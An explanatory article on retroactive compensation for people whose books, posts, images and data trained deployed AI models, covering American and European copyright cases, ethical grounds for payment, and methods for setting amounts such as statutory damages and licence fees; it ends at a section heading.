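# Retroactive Compensation for People Whose Data Trained Deployed AI Models

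## Training data, its contributors and the ways of paying them afterwards

Retroactive compensation for training data means paying people for a use of their work or personal data that has already happened. Training data is the text, images, sounds and records from which an AI model learns. A developer trains a model on books, songs, photographs and forum posts, sells access to it, and later pays some of the people behind that material, often because somebody sued. The issue became practical in the early 2020s, when companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic built chatbots on text they had mostly collected without asking. *Training on Trial*, by the copyright lawyer Bruni, reports nearly one hundred active American copyright suits over generative AI by the spring of 2026. Plaintiffs filed eight more in November 2026 alone, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*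 (Harfield, 2026).

### How a model learns, and why nobody can hand the data back

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out random. In training, the program takes in a passage up to some point and gives every possible next word a probability. The word that the author actually wrote serves as the right answer. An algorithm then nudges each parameter in whichever direction would have made that word more probable, and the program moves on to more text. Written out, one step is

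θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ; Bₖ)

Here θₖ is all the parameters after k steps, and Bₖ is the batch of text for that step. L measures how badly the program predicted the batch, ∇L is the rate at which that error changes as each parameter increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the nudge. Developers repeat the step over trillions of words. Image generators learn through similar nudges from captioned pictures.

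Pre-training is the first and largest stage. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* that data also shapes a system later. In post-training, developers adapt the model to particular tasks, often using human ratings. Once in use, the model may also draw on new material supplied with a question. A chatbot can therefore use the same newspaper article twice, first as training data and later as a page it looks up. Training raises copyright questions because the developer normally begins by copying each work into a data set, then formats and processes it (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

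If a novelist asks for a book back after the model has gone on sale, the developer can easily delete the file from the data set, but removing its effect on the model is harder. The book changed the parameters slightly at the step where it appeared, and the algorithm calculated every later change from those altered parameters. Subtracting the book's own change would therefore not produce the model that would have existed without it. The exact remedy is to train again from the start, which costs tens of millions of dollars or more for a leading model. Researchers have developed cheaper approximations, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to verify that they have removed everything. If the developer has published the parameters, other people also have copies. A court could order the developer to delete the whole model, but that would also discard what everyone else's data contributed.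 Paying the novelist is more practical than any of these remedies.

Works can still leave a recognisable trace. Cooper and colleagues cite a study that found significant memorisation of copyrighted works in models with published parameters, though the amount varied widely between models and between works.

### Why developers did not ask

Part of the explanation is scale. LAION-5B, a public data set for training image generators, holds more than five billion pairs of images and captions. Cooper and colleagues note that fewer than one in a thousand of its entries carry any licence information, and they cite an audit of data repositories that found missing, wrong or ambiguous licence information for about 65% of data sets. A developer who wanted permission would often not have known whom to ask. The law professor Matthew Sag went further in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026),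 telling the court hearing the main OpenAI cases that licensing content at internet scale is impossible.

The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, told the same court that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Evidence supports this too, at least in news. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a deal that lets Meta use News Corp's content for up to $50 million a year, and another that could bring the publisher of the *Times of India* around $5 million a year from OpenAI. The two positions fit different kinds of data, because the owner of an abandoned blog lacks the licensing department that a large publisher has.

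Anthropic first downloaded pirated books and later bought and scanned copies at a cost of "many millions of dollars", a figure that Bruni quotes from another scholar's account of the litigation. Buying a copy is not the same as obtaining a licence to train on it, but the episode suggests that, for books at least, price and speed mattered more than any impossibility of getting permission. Developers in the United States also believed, or hoped, that the law did not require them to ask permission. AI companies often keep the details of their training data confidential, so many contributors learned late or never that their work had been used.

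### Three groups of contributors

A contributor is anyone whose work or personal data was in the training data, whether or not they hold a legal right in it. Three groups of contributors have quite different legal positions, and a person can belong to more than one.

Rightsholders own the copyright in a work. Many are companies, since a newspaper group typically owns what its staff write and a record label typically owns its recordings. They bring most of the suits. In the OpenAI cases, publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

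Creators who don't own the rights to their work cannot sue over its use. A staff reporter is the clearest example, because American law treats the employer as the author of what an employee writes on the job. An academic who signed copyright over to a journal and an illustrator who sold all rights for a flat fee are in much the same position. When a developer pays the rights owner, the creator's share depends on the contract between creator and owner, which they probably signed before either had considered AI training.

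The third group consists of people whose posts, faces or voices developers used. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer rather than the person in it. A voice, as distinct from a recording of it, cannot be copyrighted. Someone who writes a long forum post does own the copyright in principle, but has usually given the platform a broad licence and has almost certainly never registered the post, which American law requires most domestic authors to do before they can sue. These people have to rely on privacy law, data-protection law and, in some American states, a right to control commercial use of one's likeness. Platforms can also bring their own claims. Reddit, a discussion site written almost entirely by its users, is suing the AI search company Perplexity over material that scrapers allegedly took from the site, and Tobitt reports that a judge has refused to dismiss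 the case. Copyright law would not oblige Reddit to share an award with the users who wrote the posts.

### Paying afterwards, and four channels for doing it

When a licence is agreed in advance, the developer pays before copying the data, and the price reflects the fact that either side can walk away. With retroactive payment, the developer has already copied the data and spent the money on training, and the contributor can no longer refuse the use. The two sides therefore bargain over the value of the contributor's legal claim, if there is one, discounted by the chance that a court would reject it. In return, the developer will normally want a release, the part of a settlement that states which claims the contributor gives up.

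Actual deals can make it hard to separate payment for past use from payment for future use. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its suit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. Such an agreement can cover both access to future articles and the settlement of claims over old ones for a single sum, and an outsider cannot tell how much was paid for each.

Contributors can be paid through four channels, one of which is a lawsuit settlement. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a class settlement with authors over books it had downloaded from pirate collections. A class settlement requires court approval and binds everyone in a defined group who does not opt out.

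Another way to pay contributors is through a collective licence, a single permission covering many rightsholders' works, which an organisation sells on their behalf. A café that plays recorded music buys one from a collecting society, which passes the money on to songwriters. A collective licence for AI could cover past training if the parties wrote it that way. Legislators can also create a statutory licence, a permission at a set price that the rightsholder cannot refuse. American law has long had one for cover versions of songs.

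Settlements and licences mostly reach people who hold rights, but the remaining two channels, data dividends and benefit-sharing funds, do not require a legal claim. A data dividend is a regular payment to a whole population, justified by the data its members contributed. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed one for California's residents in 2019 but did not say how it would work. A benefit-sharing fund collects money from those who profit from a shared resource and spends it on the group the resource came from. The Cali Fund, which opened under the United Nations biodiversity convention in 2025, invites companies that profit from genetic sequence data to contribute and aims to direct at least half of the money to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

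### Fair use in the United States

Whether American copyright law requires any payment depends on fair use, a doctrine that lets people copy protected works in some circumstances without permission or payment. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The parties in AI cases argue mainly about the first and fourth. The first favours transformative uses, which are roughly those that serve a new purpose instead of repeating the original's. The fourth concerns lost sales and, more controversially, lost licence fees.

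Two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but let the authors' claims over pirated copies proceed toward trial, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported. Those claims led to the settlement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer and did not treat the unlawful source of the books as decisive.

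The judges also disagreed about market harm. The plaintiffs had argued that a model can flood the market with competing books even if none of them copies a protected sentence, a theory known as market dilution. Alsup thought it too speculative. Chhabria took it seriously but found no evidence for it in the record, writing that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and indicating that a better-prepared plaintiff might win on it. Developers won both rulings on training, but their protection is limited because neither ruling binds other courts. Alsup's reasoning also leaves a company exposed if it built its library from pirate sites, and Chhabria's leaves room for other authors to sue with economic evidence of market dilution.

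An appeals court reached the opposite result on 29 September 2026, in a case about an older kind of AI. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Westlaw, the legal database of Thomson Reuters. ROSS trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's drafters took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, and the trial judge found that they had copied 2,243 headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that this was not fair use, because ROSS had used the material for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with its owner.

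The opinion calls the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" and notes that ROSS's program returned passages from existing court opinions and generated no new text. OpenAI can therefore argue that the ruling is irrelevant to chatbots. A newspaper can answer that a chatbot that summarises the news also competes with the source it learned from. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the point almost immediately. ROSS reportedly intends to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026).

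The largest test is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, whose court took over a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2025, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he had admitted 56 briefs from outsiders but had not ruled as of 11 November. The Justice Department had already supported the developers, arguing that training is highly transformative (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*) and that "paid licensing" would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The second argument concerns industrial policy more than copyright, and it would apply equally to any other input that a foreign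 rival gets for free.

Much may depend on whether Stein counts lost licence fees as harm. Sag's brief argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that deals made to buy access or avoid litigation do not prove a broader market. The Copyright Alliance treats the same sort of deal as proof that unlicensed training costs its members money. Bruni advises courts against counting every fee a developer might have paid, which is circular because it makes every unlicensed use harmful by definition. Bruni also advises against ignoring licensing on the ground that the use is transformative, since companies already spend tens of millions of dollars a year in that market.

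Another decision may come from California, where music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee scheduled a fair use hearing for 21 October 2026, according to the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

### The European exception and its opt-out

The European Union has no general fair use doctrine, but its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 3 covers scientific research. Article 4 covers anyone with lawful access, including companies, unless the rightsholder has opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. Neither article requires the user to pay, so a rightsholder who wants to sell licences for commercial mining has to opt out of Article 4.

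The opt-out can discourage future web crawling, but it doesn't affect copies that developers have already lawfully made, and few people knew in 2021 that there was anything to opt out of. It also works imperfectly for future copying. The EU's AI Act confirms that the exceptions apply to training, and its code of practice asks developers to respect machine-readable opt-outs, but Cooper and colleagues report that bots that fetch pages for AI systems increasingly ignore them.

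Lawyers also dispute whether the exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive covers generative AI. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, insists that it does, according to the think tank CEPA, while the European Parliament has explored making developers buy licences. The question has reached the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*, which a Budapest court referred in April 2025. Like Company, a press publisher, alleges that Google's chatbot displayed substantial parts of its articles between June 2023 and February 2024, and that Google trained on them without a licence. The Budapest court's questions include the scope of Article 4, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*.

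The judges heard the case in March 2026. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises them, delivered an opinion on 3 November, according to Digital Policy Alert. A judgment usually follows some months later, and the judges are free to disagree with the opinion. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urge them to be cautious. If the Court decides that Article 4 covers generative training, rightsholders who never opted out will have no copyright claim in the EU for lawful mining of their works. If it decides that Article 4 does not, developers who copied works in Europe without a licence may have needed one all along. The Court could also rule only on the chatbot's answers and leave training for another case.

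## Deciding whether payment is owed, and to whom

Courts in the United States and Europe may yet decide that copyright law requires no payment for training. Developers could still owe something, because breaking the law is only one of several reasons to pay someone. Five reasons come up in the debate, and they support paying different recipients.

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a large library of books and most of the public web, and is deciding which of four people to pay. One wrote a novel in the training data but sold the copyright to a publisher. One gave advice on a forum for years. One appears in a photograph that a friend put online and the developer's scraper collected. The fourth is a translator whose texts were not in the training data, but whose former clients now use the model instead.

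### A legal wrong

The most familiar argument for payment is that the developer violated people's legal rights by copying or training on their data, and that anyone who violates another person's legal right must make up for it. Few people dispute that violators must make up for what they did. Whether the developer violated a right depends on fair use and its foreign counterparts, so the answer varies by country and, as Anthropic's settlement over pirated books illustrates, with how the developer got its copies.

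If a developer did break the law, it owes payment to whoever holds the right. For the novel, that is the publisher, and the novelist receives only what their contract provides. The forum poster, whose copyright is almost certainly unregistered, has weaker claims than the platform. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic over alleged scraping, claiming breach of contract and other state-law violations. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a federal court held that copyright law did not preempt (override) these claims and let them proceed in state court. The ruling did not decide whether Reddit should win, and Reddit's users would have no automatic share if it did.

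The person in the photograph has to rely on privacy law. *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data* (Li and Lee, 2026) describes how Clearview AI collected billions of images from social media to build a facial recognition system and faced legal action in North America, Europe and Australia. The paper also cites a $650 million settlement over Facebook's facial recognition feature, which shows that such claims can succeed. But American plaintiffs have to show a concrete injury, and a judge dismissed privacy claims against the code-hosting site GitHub because the plaintiffs had not shown one. The translator has no legal claim, since the developer used nothing of theirs.

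### Unjust enrichment

Courts sometimes order payment even when nobody broke the law. Under the doctrine of unjust enrichment, a person who gains at someone else's expense and has no good reason to keep the gain must return it or pay for it. The estate of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells became the HeLa line, sued on this ground.

*Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, 2025) explains the doctrine with two examples. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger is owed the usual fee, even though the patient did nothing wrong, because the doctor never offered to work for free. But a homeowner who installs security cameras cannot bill the neighbours for making their houses safer. The homeowner knew that the neighbours would benefit and didn't ask them to pay before installing the cameras, which counts as waiving payment.

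The argument for paying contributors is that developers gained from their work and at their expense, and that contributors had not waived payment. Most of the dispute is about whether they waived it. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan point out that third parties uploaded much of the material, and that authors who publish online don't agree to every commercial use, least of all one that might replace them. They add that nobody could have waived payment for a use that nobody foresaw. That last point is persuasive for a novel published in 2005 but much less so for a post written in 2026. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), a study of what creative workers want from AI companies, found that everyone in its sample wanted payment for training. What they want now is only weak evidence of what they had accepted when they published.

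A passer-by who gives first aid gets no fee, because amateurs normally don't expect one. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would therefore let courts order payment to professionals, such as authors and reporters, while treating most amateurs as having waived it. This gives the novelist an argument based on labour, although the publisher can reply that it bought what that labour produced. The forum poster probably gets nothing. This approach keeps the number of claims manageable, but it makes payment depend on who expected it rather than on how useful their text was. A retired engineer's answers may have improved the model more than a mediocre novel did. Li and Lee put more weight on the lack of consent, which would help the person in the photograph.

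It can also be hard to show that the gain came at the contributor's expense, because the contributor still has the original after it is copied. Li and Lee answer that the owner lost a licence fee. That is plausible for a publisher's catalogue, but nobody would have bought a licence for one forum post.

In the United States, federal copyright law can also preempt unjust enrichment claims. In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). The lawyer Sookman (2025) explains that the claim was preempted because the dispute concerned literary works and the claim protected rights equivalent to those in the Copyright Act. Reddit's unjust enrichment claim avoided this result because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards, according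 to Mondaq. Two voice actors suing the company Lovo lost their unjust enrichment claim because of a New York statute on the use of people's identities. Li and Lee report that English courts are more flexible and allow recovery for unjust enrichment alongside a copyright claim.

### Rectifying past injustice

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received through a just transfer, even if the resulting distribution is unequal. But if someone broke the rules of acquisition or transfer, his principle of rectification requires estimating what everyone would have held without the injustice and moving holdings towards that.

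Applying this to training data requires assuming that contributors justly owned something and that developers took it without a valid transfer. The taking can be unjust even if a statute allowed it. But libertarians disagree about whether anyone can own a text in this sense. A novelist whose novel is copied still has the novel, and a ban on copying limits what other people may do with their own computers.

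Estimating what would otherwise have happened is harder. If the developer would have bought a licence, the owner should now get roughly its price. If the developer would have used a different book, the owner would have received nothing, so there is nothing to rectify. It is reasonable to guess that the developer would have bought a licence from a major publisher, but not from a forum poster. The gains have also spread to employees, pension funds and customers who did nothing wrong. Nozick raised general questions of this sort but did not settle them.

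Who is owed payment on this ground depends on earlier transfers of the copyright. If a novelist freely sold it to a publisher, the compensation is owed to the publisher. If the publisher obtained it by fraud, that transfer needs rectifying too. Nozick would not have counted the translator's loss of clients to a cheaper competitor as an injustice.

### Sharing a joint gain

Another argument is that developers and contributors made the model together, on the assumption that people who jointly produce a gain should share it unless they were already paid or agreed to go without. This argument doesn't depend on anyone having stolen anything. Developers have supplied evidence that the contributions mattered. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic told the court hearing the song lyrics case that training a general-purpose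 model required essentially all publicly available text.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives an example of how unevenly the gains can be shared. A developer trains a medical model on records from public hospitals in poorer areas, and private clinics then use it to treat richer patients. Most of the people who bore the privacy risk do not benefit.

Partners in a joint project normally choose to join it, but contributors did not know there was a project. They look more like unpaid suppliers, who are usually entitled to a price, not a share of the profits. It is also unclear who counts as a contributor, since the forum poster learned from teachers and other posters. One could count only people whose material went directly into the model and whom nobody has paid for that use. That includes the novelist, the poster and the person in the photograph, along with authors who died centuries ago.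 Most of them would be impossible to identify and their shares would be tiny, so a payment to a group fits this ground for compensation better than millions of individual cheques.

### Helping people whom AI displaces

The remaining argument is based on lost income. *Dream machine* (2026), on the creative economy, describes a common version, which holds that AI trained on creators' unpaid work will eventually replace them, so failing to license their work moves wealth from many working creatives to a few technology companies. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) similarly warns that a model trained on a creator's lifetime of work can imitate their style and threaten their livelihood.

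Two claims for compensation are easily confused. The first is that developers used people's own work to compete with them, so a recipient must have both contributed data and lost income. A novelist whose books were in the training data and whose sales fell because of AI qualifies, but a translator who lost clients to a model that wasn't trained on her texts does not. The second claim is that society should help people who lose their livelihood to a technology that benefits everyone else, and on this basis the translator qualifies fully. Another translator whose texts were in the training data may have lost the same clients to the same model, and it would be strange to help only the one whose texts were used.

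But if need is the reason for payment, it matters little whether someone's work was used in training. A warehouse worker replaced by a robot has as good a claim as someone whose work was used, and general taxes could pay for both claims. Competition does not normally create a debt either. A new restaurant owes nothing to the one it drives out of business. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) suggest that AI trained on people's works may wholly or partly displace millions of workers. Losses on that scale would be a good reason for public support, but they would not clearly mean that a particular developer owes a particular translator.

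| Reason for paying | Novelist | Forum poster | Person in the photograph | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal wrong | Only through the publisher | Rarely; the platform has better claims | Perhaps, under privacy law | No |
| Unjust enrichment | Perhaps; the publisher may claim instead | Probably not | Disputed | No |
| Rectification | Not if the sale to the publisher was fair | Only if the platform's terms did not allow the use | Only if people own their likeness | No |
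| Joint gain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Displacement | If AI reduced their income | If AI reduced their income | If AI reduced their income | Yes, if based on need |

A payment to the publisher could therefore settle the copyright claim in full and still leave all four people with nothing.

### The case that developers owe nothing

Novelists read hundreds of other people's novels and owe the authors nothing beyond the price of the books. Many defenders of free training think machines should have the same freedom. *Promote the Progress, Legalize Learning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) argues that learning "by brains or machines" is not a copyright matter and recommends regulating what models produce, not what they learn from. Lemley and Casey's *Fair Learning* (2021) made an early case for adapting fair use to machine learning. The argument still has some appeal in court. At the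 October 2026 hearing on song lyrics, the judge appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defence (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*).

Atkinson (2025) replies in *Unfair Learning* that every argument for exempting AI applies at least as well to people, so accepting those arguments would mean that almost nobody had to pay for a copyrighted work again. This is a good reply to developers who used pirated books, because human readers also need a lawful copy. It is weaker against developers who bought their copies.

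Another reply is that machine learning is too unlike human learning for the comparison to hold. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.'*, argue that letting people learn freely from others' work was a sensible rule because no person could memorise thousands of artists' works and instantly produce variations on them. Judge Chhabria's concern about market dilution supports a similar conclusion. According to Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, the judge found it hard to justify copying books without permission to build such a lucrative tool. These are good reasons to reconsider the rule, but they don't show that developers broke the existing one.

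Developers can also argue, correctly, that nearly any single book or post adds almost nothing to a model, but many such items together can add a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained on n similar books is worth ln n units. With a million books it is worth about 13.8 units, and removing any one of them lowers that by about a millionth of a unit. If the developer paid every author that much, the payments would add up to about 1 unit, or 7% of the model's value, even though a model trained on only one book would be worth nothing. Still, an individual claim is usually small, and sometimes smaller than the cost of sending the money. Contributions are also unequal. Research on data valuation suggests that performance depends heavily on a small, high-quality part of the data, such as professional journalism and curated books.

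Finally, contributors benefit from AI as users. The forum poster may well get more value from a free chatbot than anyone would have paid for the posts. This is a serious objection to the joint gain argument, especially when a developer publishes its model for anyone to use, because contributors then already share in the gain. The objection is much weaker against a legal claim, since a company that pirates a publisher's books still owes the publisher even if it offers the publisher a useful product. Access to a chatbot also doesn't replace the clients the translator has lost.

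Together, these objections make a personal payment to the forum poster hard to defend. They are weakest against paying a publisher whose books the AI developer took from a pirate site.

### Learnright: a new right over training

Pasquale, Malone and Ting want to change the law rather than wait for courts to interpret it. They would add a "learnright", an exclusive right to license a work for AI training, to the six exclusive rights that American copyright owners already have. People could still learn from the work freely. Eastwood reports in *How ‘learnrights’ would compensate creators for AI model training* that Malone first suggested the idea in 2023.

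Owners would have to register the works they wanted to protect. Agents would then negotiate on behalf of many owners at once, and the government would not set prices. Malone and Pasquale would enforce this with compulsory audits of training data, rewards for whistleblowers and penalties well above the licence fee. They expect many people would not bother to register material of little value, so developers would not need permission for every post on the web.

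The proposal's supporters argue partly that creators may produce less if AI companies can use their work for free. That is a reason to pay for future works, but not for existing ones, since a novel that has already been written will still exist if its author goes unpaid. Supporters also find it troubling that American AI companies accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of stealing from them while using other people's works without payment. This is a double standard, but a developer could resolve it by dropping its complaint against DeepSeek, without paying creators.

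RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* welcomes the proposal by Pasquale and colleagues but lists several gaps. The proposal has no statutory definition of learning. A single agent for all the large news publishers could charge monopoly prices, while a few large AI companies could push prices down. It is also unclear what would happen if the Supreme Court held that training is fair use.

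The proposal's most important gap for retroactive compensation is that it does not specify whether retraining would need a licence, or whether a licence would cover only the original training or also the continued use of what a model had learned. If it covered only new training, a developer could keep selling an old model without paying, whereas covering continued use would let owners charge for models that already exist. Either way, the right would belong to copyright holders, so the novelist would again depend on the publisher, and the person in the photograph and the translator would get nothing.

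### Why later fixes do not undo an infringement

A developer facing a claim might offer to repair the model instead of paying. It could filter the model's answers so they never reproduce the novel, or use machine unlearning to remove the novel's influence. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* that neither step removes liability for what the developer has already done.

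Utsunomiya and colleagues assume the best case for the engineers, in which the repaired model gives each answer to each prompt with the same probability as a model retrained from scratch without the disputed works. Nobody could then tell the two models apart by using them. Even so, they argue, the infringement was complete when the developer made the unauthorised copy. Changing the model's answers later does not undo it, just as a thief who returns the goods has still committed theft, though the return may reduce the penalty.

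They also argue that the trained parameters can themselves be a copy, because the parameters are stored permanently and someone may be able to extract the work from them. This is convincing for a filter, which leaves the parameters unchanged, but less so for perfect unlearning, where by assumption no prompt would recover more of the novel than it would from a model that was never trained on it.

Utsunomiya and colleagues openly assume that unlicensed training infringes copyright, and their whole argument depends on this assumption. They defend it by noting that training repeatedly copies works into a computer's memory and that the resulting models compete with those works. But Judges Alsup and Chhabria both found fair use on the records before them. If training is lawful, it leaves no past infringement to cure, although a developer may still have used pirated copies or broken a website's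 terms.

The assumption also conflicts with the unjust enrichment argument. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan try to avoid preemption by claiming that training, as distinct from assembling the data, involves no copying in the legal sense, while Utsunomiya and colleagues' argument requires that it does. The choice also affects how much the developer owes. If training is a legal wrong, a court may order disgorgement, making the developer give up its gains and perhaps even the model. If the developer was unjustly enriched without committing a wrong, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would have it pay a reasonable fee and continue.

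Payment can settle a completed infringement even though, like filtering, it cannot undo it. Courts routinely award money for wrongs that nobody can reverse, and a rightsholder can sign a release. The original copying remains unauthorised, however, and whether money can stand in for the missing consent is partly a question of legitimacy. If the parameters still contain a copy, the developer must not only pay for past use but also get permission to keep using the model. If training was lawful, the publisher has no copyright claim over it to settle, and the case for paying anyone has to rest on fairness or need.

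## Setting the total amount

Once a developer or a court has decided that payment is due, there are five common ways to set the total: damages that a statute sets for each work, the fee a willing buyer would have paid, the developer's gain, the contributor's loss, and a share of the developer's revenue. They measure different things, and their totals for the same books can differ by a factor of several thousand.

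The books in Anthropic's settlement are a convenient test case. There are 482,460 of them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

| Method | Per book | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages, innocent infringer | $200 | $96 million |
| Statutory damages, ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
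| Statutory damages, ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Statutory damages, wilful maximum | $150,000 | $72 billion |
| Licence fee, at HarperCollins's price for three years | $5,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Developer's gain, as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 | Nothing | Nothing (a loss of $567 million) |
| Contributor's loss, as one missed sale at an assumed $20 | $20 | $9.6 million |
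| Revenue share, at an assumed 1% of a year's revenue | About $1,680 | $810 million |
| Settlement, at the rounded figure of $3,000 | $3,000 | $1.45 billion |

The settlement fund itself is $1.5 billion, which works out at about $3,109 a book before fees and costs.

### Statutory damages per work

American law lets a copyright owner claim damages within a fixed range instead of proving a loss. *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement* sets that range at $750 to $30,000 for each work, and the court awards the amount it considers just. If the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the infringer proves that it had no reason to think it was infringing, the court may award as little as $200, though a company that downloaded books from pirate sites would struggle to prove this.

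Statutory damages are useful when an owner has clearly lost something but nobody can measure the loss. The award depends on the number of works, not on how many copies the developer made or what it earned from them. An anthology counts as one work, however many stories it contains. Unregistered books usually don't count, because owners generally have to register a work before it is infringed to claim statutory damages. The Anthropic settlement likewise covers only books that met registration deadlines.

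A range of statutory damages that produces sensible awards for one film can produce absurd ones for half a million books. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when it agreed to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, paying the wilful maximum for every book would have taken about thirteen years of sales. The court noted that the settlement's $3,000 a book is four times the ordinary minimum, which is also the most common award in copyright cases, but it is only 2% of the wilful maximum. Neither comparison helps establish what the books were worth to a model.

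### What a willing buyer would have paid

A second approach estimates the fee the developer and the owner would have agreed on beforehand. This fits the rectification argument and is close to the reasonable fee that some scholars propose for unjust enrichment.

For books, the best evidence is a deal that HarperCollins announced in November 2024. The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books* reports that Microsoft is the buyer and that the price is $5,000 a book for three years, with half going to the author. The licence covers selected older non-fiction whose authors opt in. According to The Bookseller, the model must not output more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book, and the buyer promised not to scrape pirate sites.

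At that price, the settlement list would cost $2.4 billion for three years, about $1 billion more than Anthropic paid. The total is probably too high, because it assumes that a buyer would have wanted every book at the full price. A company facing such a bill might have taken a tenth of the list. *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (Stratton, 2025) quotes Meta's comment to the US Copyright Office that training data is "highly substitutable". The owner of an ordinary novel has little bargaining power if a large and varied collection works equally well without it, though the owner of a famous one might have refused $5,000.

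The $5,000 price makes even less sense for a whole training set. For a 100,000-word book, it works out to five cents a word. Sag notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At five cents a word, that much text would cost more than $500 billion.

Other published prices are hard to compare because buyers got different things. The table draws on deals collected in *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) and *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026). It also draws on Sag's account of the terms and the Meta deal mentioned earlier.

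| Deal | Published price | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|
| Books: HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a title for three years | Training on selected non-fiction, with limits on output |
| News: News Corp and OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | Mainly access to paywalled articles and permission to show summaries |
| News: News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Use of its content in Meta's AI products |
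| News and magazines: Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | $16 million a year | Access for a limited time |
| Forum posts: Reddit and Google | $60 million a year | Mainly reliable access to users' posts |
| Images: Shutterstock and AI developers | Several licences worth at least $10 million each, 2023–2024 | Use of its image library; no published price per image |

Only the HarperCollins deal sets a price for training on identifiable works. Reddit could not sue Google for infringing the copyright in its users' posts, so Sag concludes that Google's fee is more for access than for copyright. A news publisher's fee may be largely for articles that the chatbot looks up after training. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) objects that looking up articles would be useless without a trained model, so a fee for lookups alone leaves the training material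 unpaid for. This is a fair criticism of the contracts, but it doesn't show what a fee for training would have been.

The published prices are also a small and unrepresentative sample. Jia and colleagues found 73 public deals, 57 of which disclosed no amount. Brookings reports that direct deals go mainly to well-known publishers, which are also the most able to sue.

A deal that a company signs under threat of a lawsuit is weak evidence of a market price, because the developer is paying partly for the data and partly to avoid a trial. With damages of up to $150,000 a work, avoiding the trial may be worth far more to the developer than the data. But a publisher that expects to lose on fair use may accept much less than its articles are worth. An outsider who sees only the final sum cannot tell whether the threat raised or lowered it. Anthropic's settlement is a particularly poor guide to the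 price of training data, because the company had already won on training and was paying over pirated copies. HarperCollins's price is better evidence, but authors were already suing Microsoft at the time, and Publishers Weekly (2024) quotes a description of the deal as "a one off" that sets no precedent.

### The circularity problem

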